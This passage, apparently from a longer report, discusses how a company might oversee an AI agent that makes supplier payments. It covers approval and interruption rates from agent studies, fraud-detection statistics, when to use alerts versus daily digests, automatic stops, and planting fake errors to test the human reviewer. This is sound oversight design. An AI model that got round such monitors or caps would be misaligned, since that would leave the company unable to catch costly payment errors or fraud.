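People don't necessarily abandon supervision when they stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

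Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many serious errors people missed. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections. An engineer who often tells the agent which file to use might still overlook a dangerous command.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real users of the same product, found a lower interruption rate of about 3.5% to 5.2%. In about 46% of cases, users asked for a correction after the agent had finished. That works for code because a programmer can usually run and change it before release. A controller who reads the digest also corrects finished work, but by then the company has already paid the supplier.

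Anthropic acknowledges that its results may not apply to finance, where checking an agent's output can take considerable effort. An experienced controller who relaxes her checks may therefore get less warning of her mistakes than an experienced programmer would.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant admitted approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A controller would feel the same pressure at month-end, when the company also has the most entries to check.

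### Frauds that last for a year

Knight's loss built up in 45 minutes, but people who steal from their employers usually take much longer. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyses 2,402 such cases from 143 countries and territories, reported by ACFE members who investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. For billing schemes, in which an employee gets the company to pay false or inflated invoices, the median was 14 months.

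Billing schemes typically cost $6,400 a month. Three false carton invoices would add up to almost that much, and the example company makes about 8,000 payments a month. Over 14 months, the controller would read nearly 300 digests while the fraud continued. More frequent digests wouldn't help much, because she already gets one every day. She needs a rule or a supplier's complaint that makes her look at those three invoices.

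Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. A daily digest is a form of management review, so the company shouldn't expect it to find most frauds. Customers gave 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%, which is a good reason to list their complaints in the digest. Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions typically detected frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one.

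Automated monitoring seems to find frauds sooner. According to ACFE, frauds detected this way had lasted a median of seven months, compared with eight for account reconciliation and 12 for management review. Software may catch the easier cases, so a company that relies on management review wouldn't necessarily find frauds five months sooner by buying it. The report also leaves out undetected frauds, which may last longer.

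Finding a fraud early limits the loss. The median was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and over $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years.

### Choosing between an alert and a digest

The example company should send an immediate alert when the harm could grow quickly or be hard to reverse. It can leave slower, correctable errors for the digest.

| Event | How quickly someone must act | What the company should do |
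|---|---|---|
| The agent sends payments that match no unpaid invoice | Within seconds | Stop the agent automatically, then phone the controller |
| A supplier says it never asked to change its bank account | Within minutes, if the company has already paid | Phone the controller, who calls the bank |
| The agent requests an unusual wire transfer | Before the money leaves | Hold the wire until someone approves it |
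| The agent pays a $1,450 invoice twice by ACH | Within the five banking days for a reversal | List it in the next digest |
| The agent codes cartons as equipment | Before the month's accounts close | List it in the next digest |
| A supplier repeatedly bills just under a limit | After enough invoices to show a pattern | List it in the quarterly review |

An alert alone would be too slow for the first event. If a fault made the agent send a $2,000 payment every second, it would reach the $1 million cap in eight minutes and 20 seconds. The controller could be in a meeting for that long, so the payment system has to stop the agent before alerting her.

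Each new alert rule makes the others easier to ignore. If a rule flagged 1% of payments for immediate attention, the controller would get four alerts a day, or about 1,000 a year. If two of those were real emergencies, she would answer about 500 false alarms for each real one. A narrower rule might produce 24 alerts a year and still catch both emergencies, so one alert in 12 would be real. It might also miss one, in which case she wouldn't see it until the next digest, and the cap would have to limit the loss until then.

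Someone also has to answer alerts at night and at weekends, since a 40-hour working week leaves 128 hours uncovered. Employees could take turns on call, but that would be expensive and unpleasant for a problem that might occur twice a year. It would be cheaper to let the agent make payments only while the controller or her deputy is at work.

Agent users don't seem to want only alerts. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, while two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is tiny, and the survey measured preferences rather than how well each approach catches errors. Still, a controller who likes the digest is more likely to keep reading it.

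### One person who has to answer

Knight sent its emails to a group, so each recipient could reasonably assume somebody else was dealing with them. The example company should name one employee to read the digest and answer alerts, and a deputy to cover her holidays. If she doesn't acknowledge an alert within ten minutes, the system should call the deputy. The agent should stay stopped until one of them has investigated.

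Reviewing Tuesday's payments took an hour and 33 minutes. At that rate, a review every workday would take nearly eight hours a week. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, advises managers to count supervision as work and leave enough time for it. If the controller's day is already full when the company adds the digest, she will probably skim it.

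### Planting errors to test the reviewer

The invented exceptions the company could plant in its digest each month are called seeded errors. The Anthropic and Dissanayake experiments both used them. In Anthropic's test, approving the dangerous command did nothing because the researchers had changed only the text the testers saw. The company should likewise put a false payment in the digest but not in the bank or the ledger.

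Suppose an internal auditor adds a fake $2,000 payment for cartons to the random sample that the controller reviews. He attaches a realistic invoice for 500 cartons and a delivery receipt for 450, and stores a sealed note of what he did. The controller passes the test if she spots the missing 50 cartons. As soon as she reports them, he tells her the payment is fake so that she doesn't phone a supplier about it. If she misses them, he tells her that afternoon.

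The planted errors can't be too easy to catch. Spotting a $90,000 payment to an unknown supplier would show that she opened the digest, but not that she compares receipts with invoices. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily noticed faulty work when a check failed, but had trouble when everything looked fine.

Telling reviewers what they missed may improve their work. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Practice may explain part of that gain.

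The extra care may not last, though. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. Although these numbers are small and the programming tasks varied in difficulty, the results are still a reason to plant a few errors every month instead of running one large test a year.

A few tests can't measure the controller's detection rate precisely. If she catches eight of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%. If the company plants three errors a month for a year and she catches 29 of the 36, that range narrows to about 65% to 90%. The company should also keep a separate count for each kind of error, because she might catch every duplicate and still miss most short deliveries.

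Planted errors create extra work for the auditor, who has to prepare them, and for the controller, who spends time on payments that never happened. The false documents could also confuse an outside auditor unless the company keeps them apart from the real records. The worst outcome would be the controller dismissing a real theft as another test, so she has to treat every suspicious payment as real until the auditor tells her otherwise.

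The same method works for alerts. Once a quarter, the company can send an unannounced false alarm and time how long someone takes to stop the agent. It should choose a quiet hour, because the agent will make no payments during the test. If nobody responds within ten minutes and the deputy's phone doesn't ring, the company should fix the alert before it lets the agent pay anyone else.
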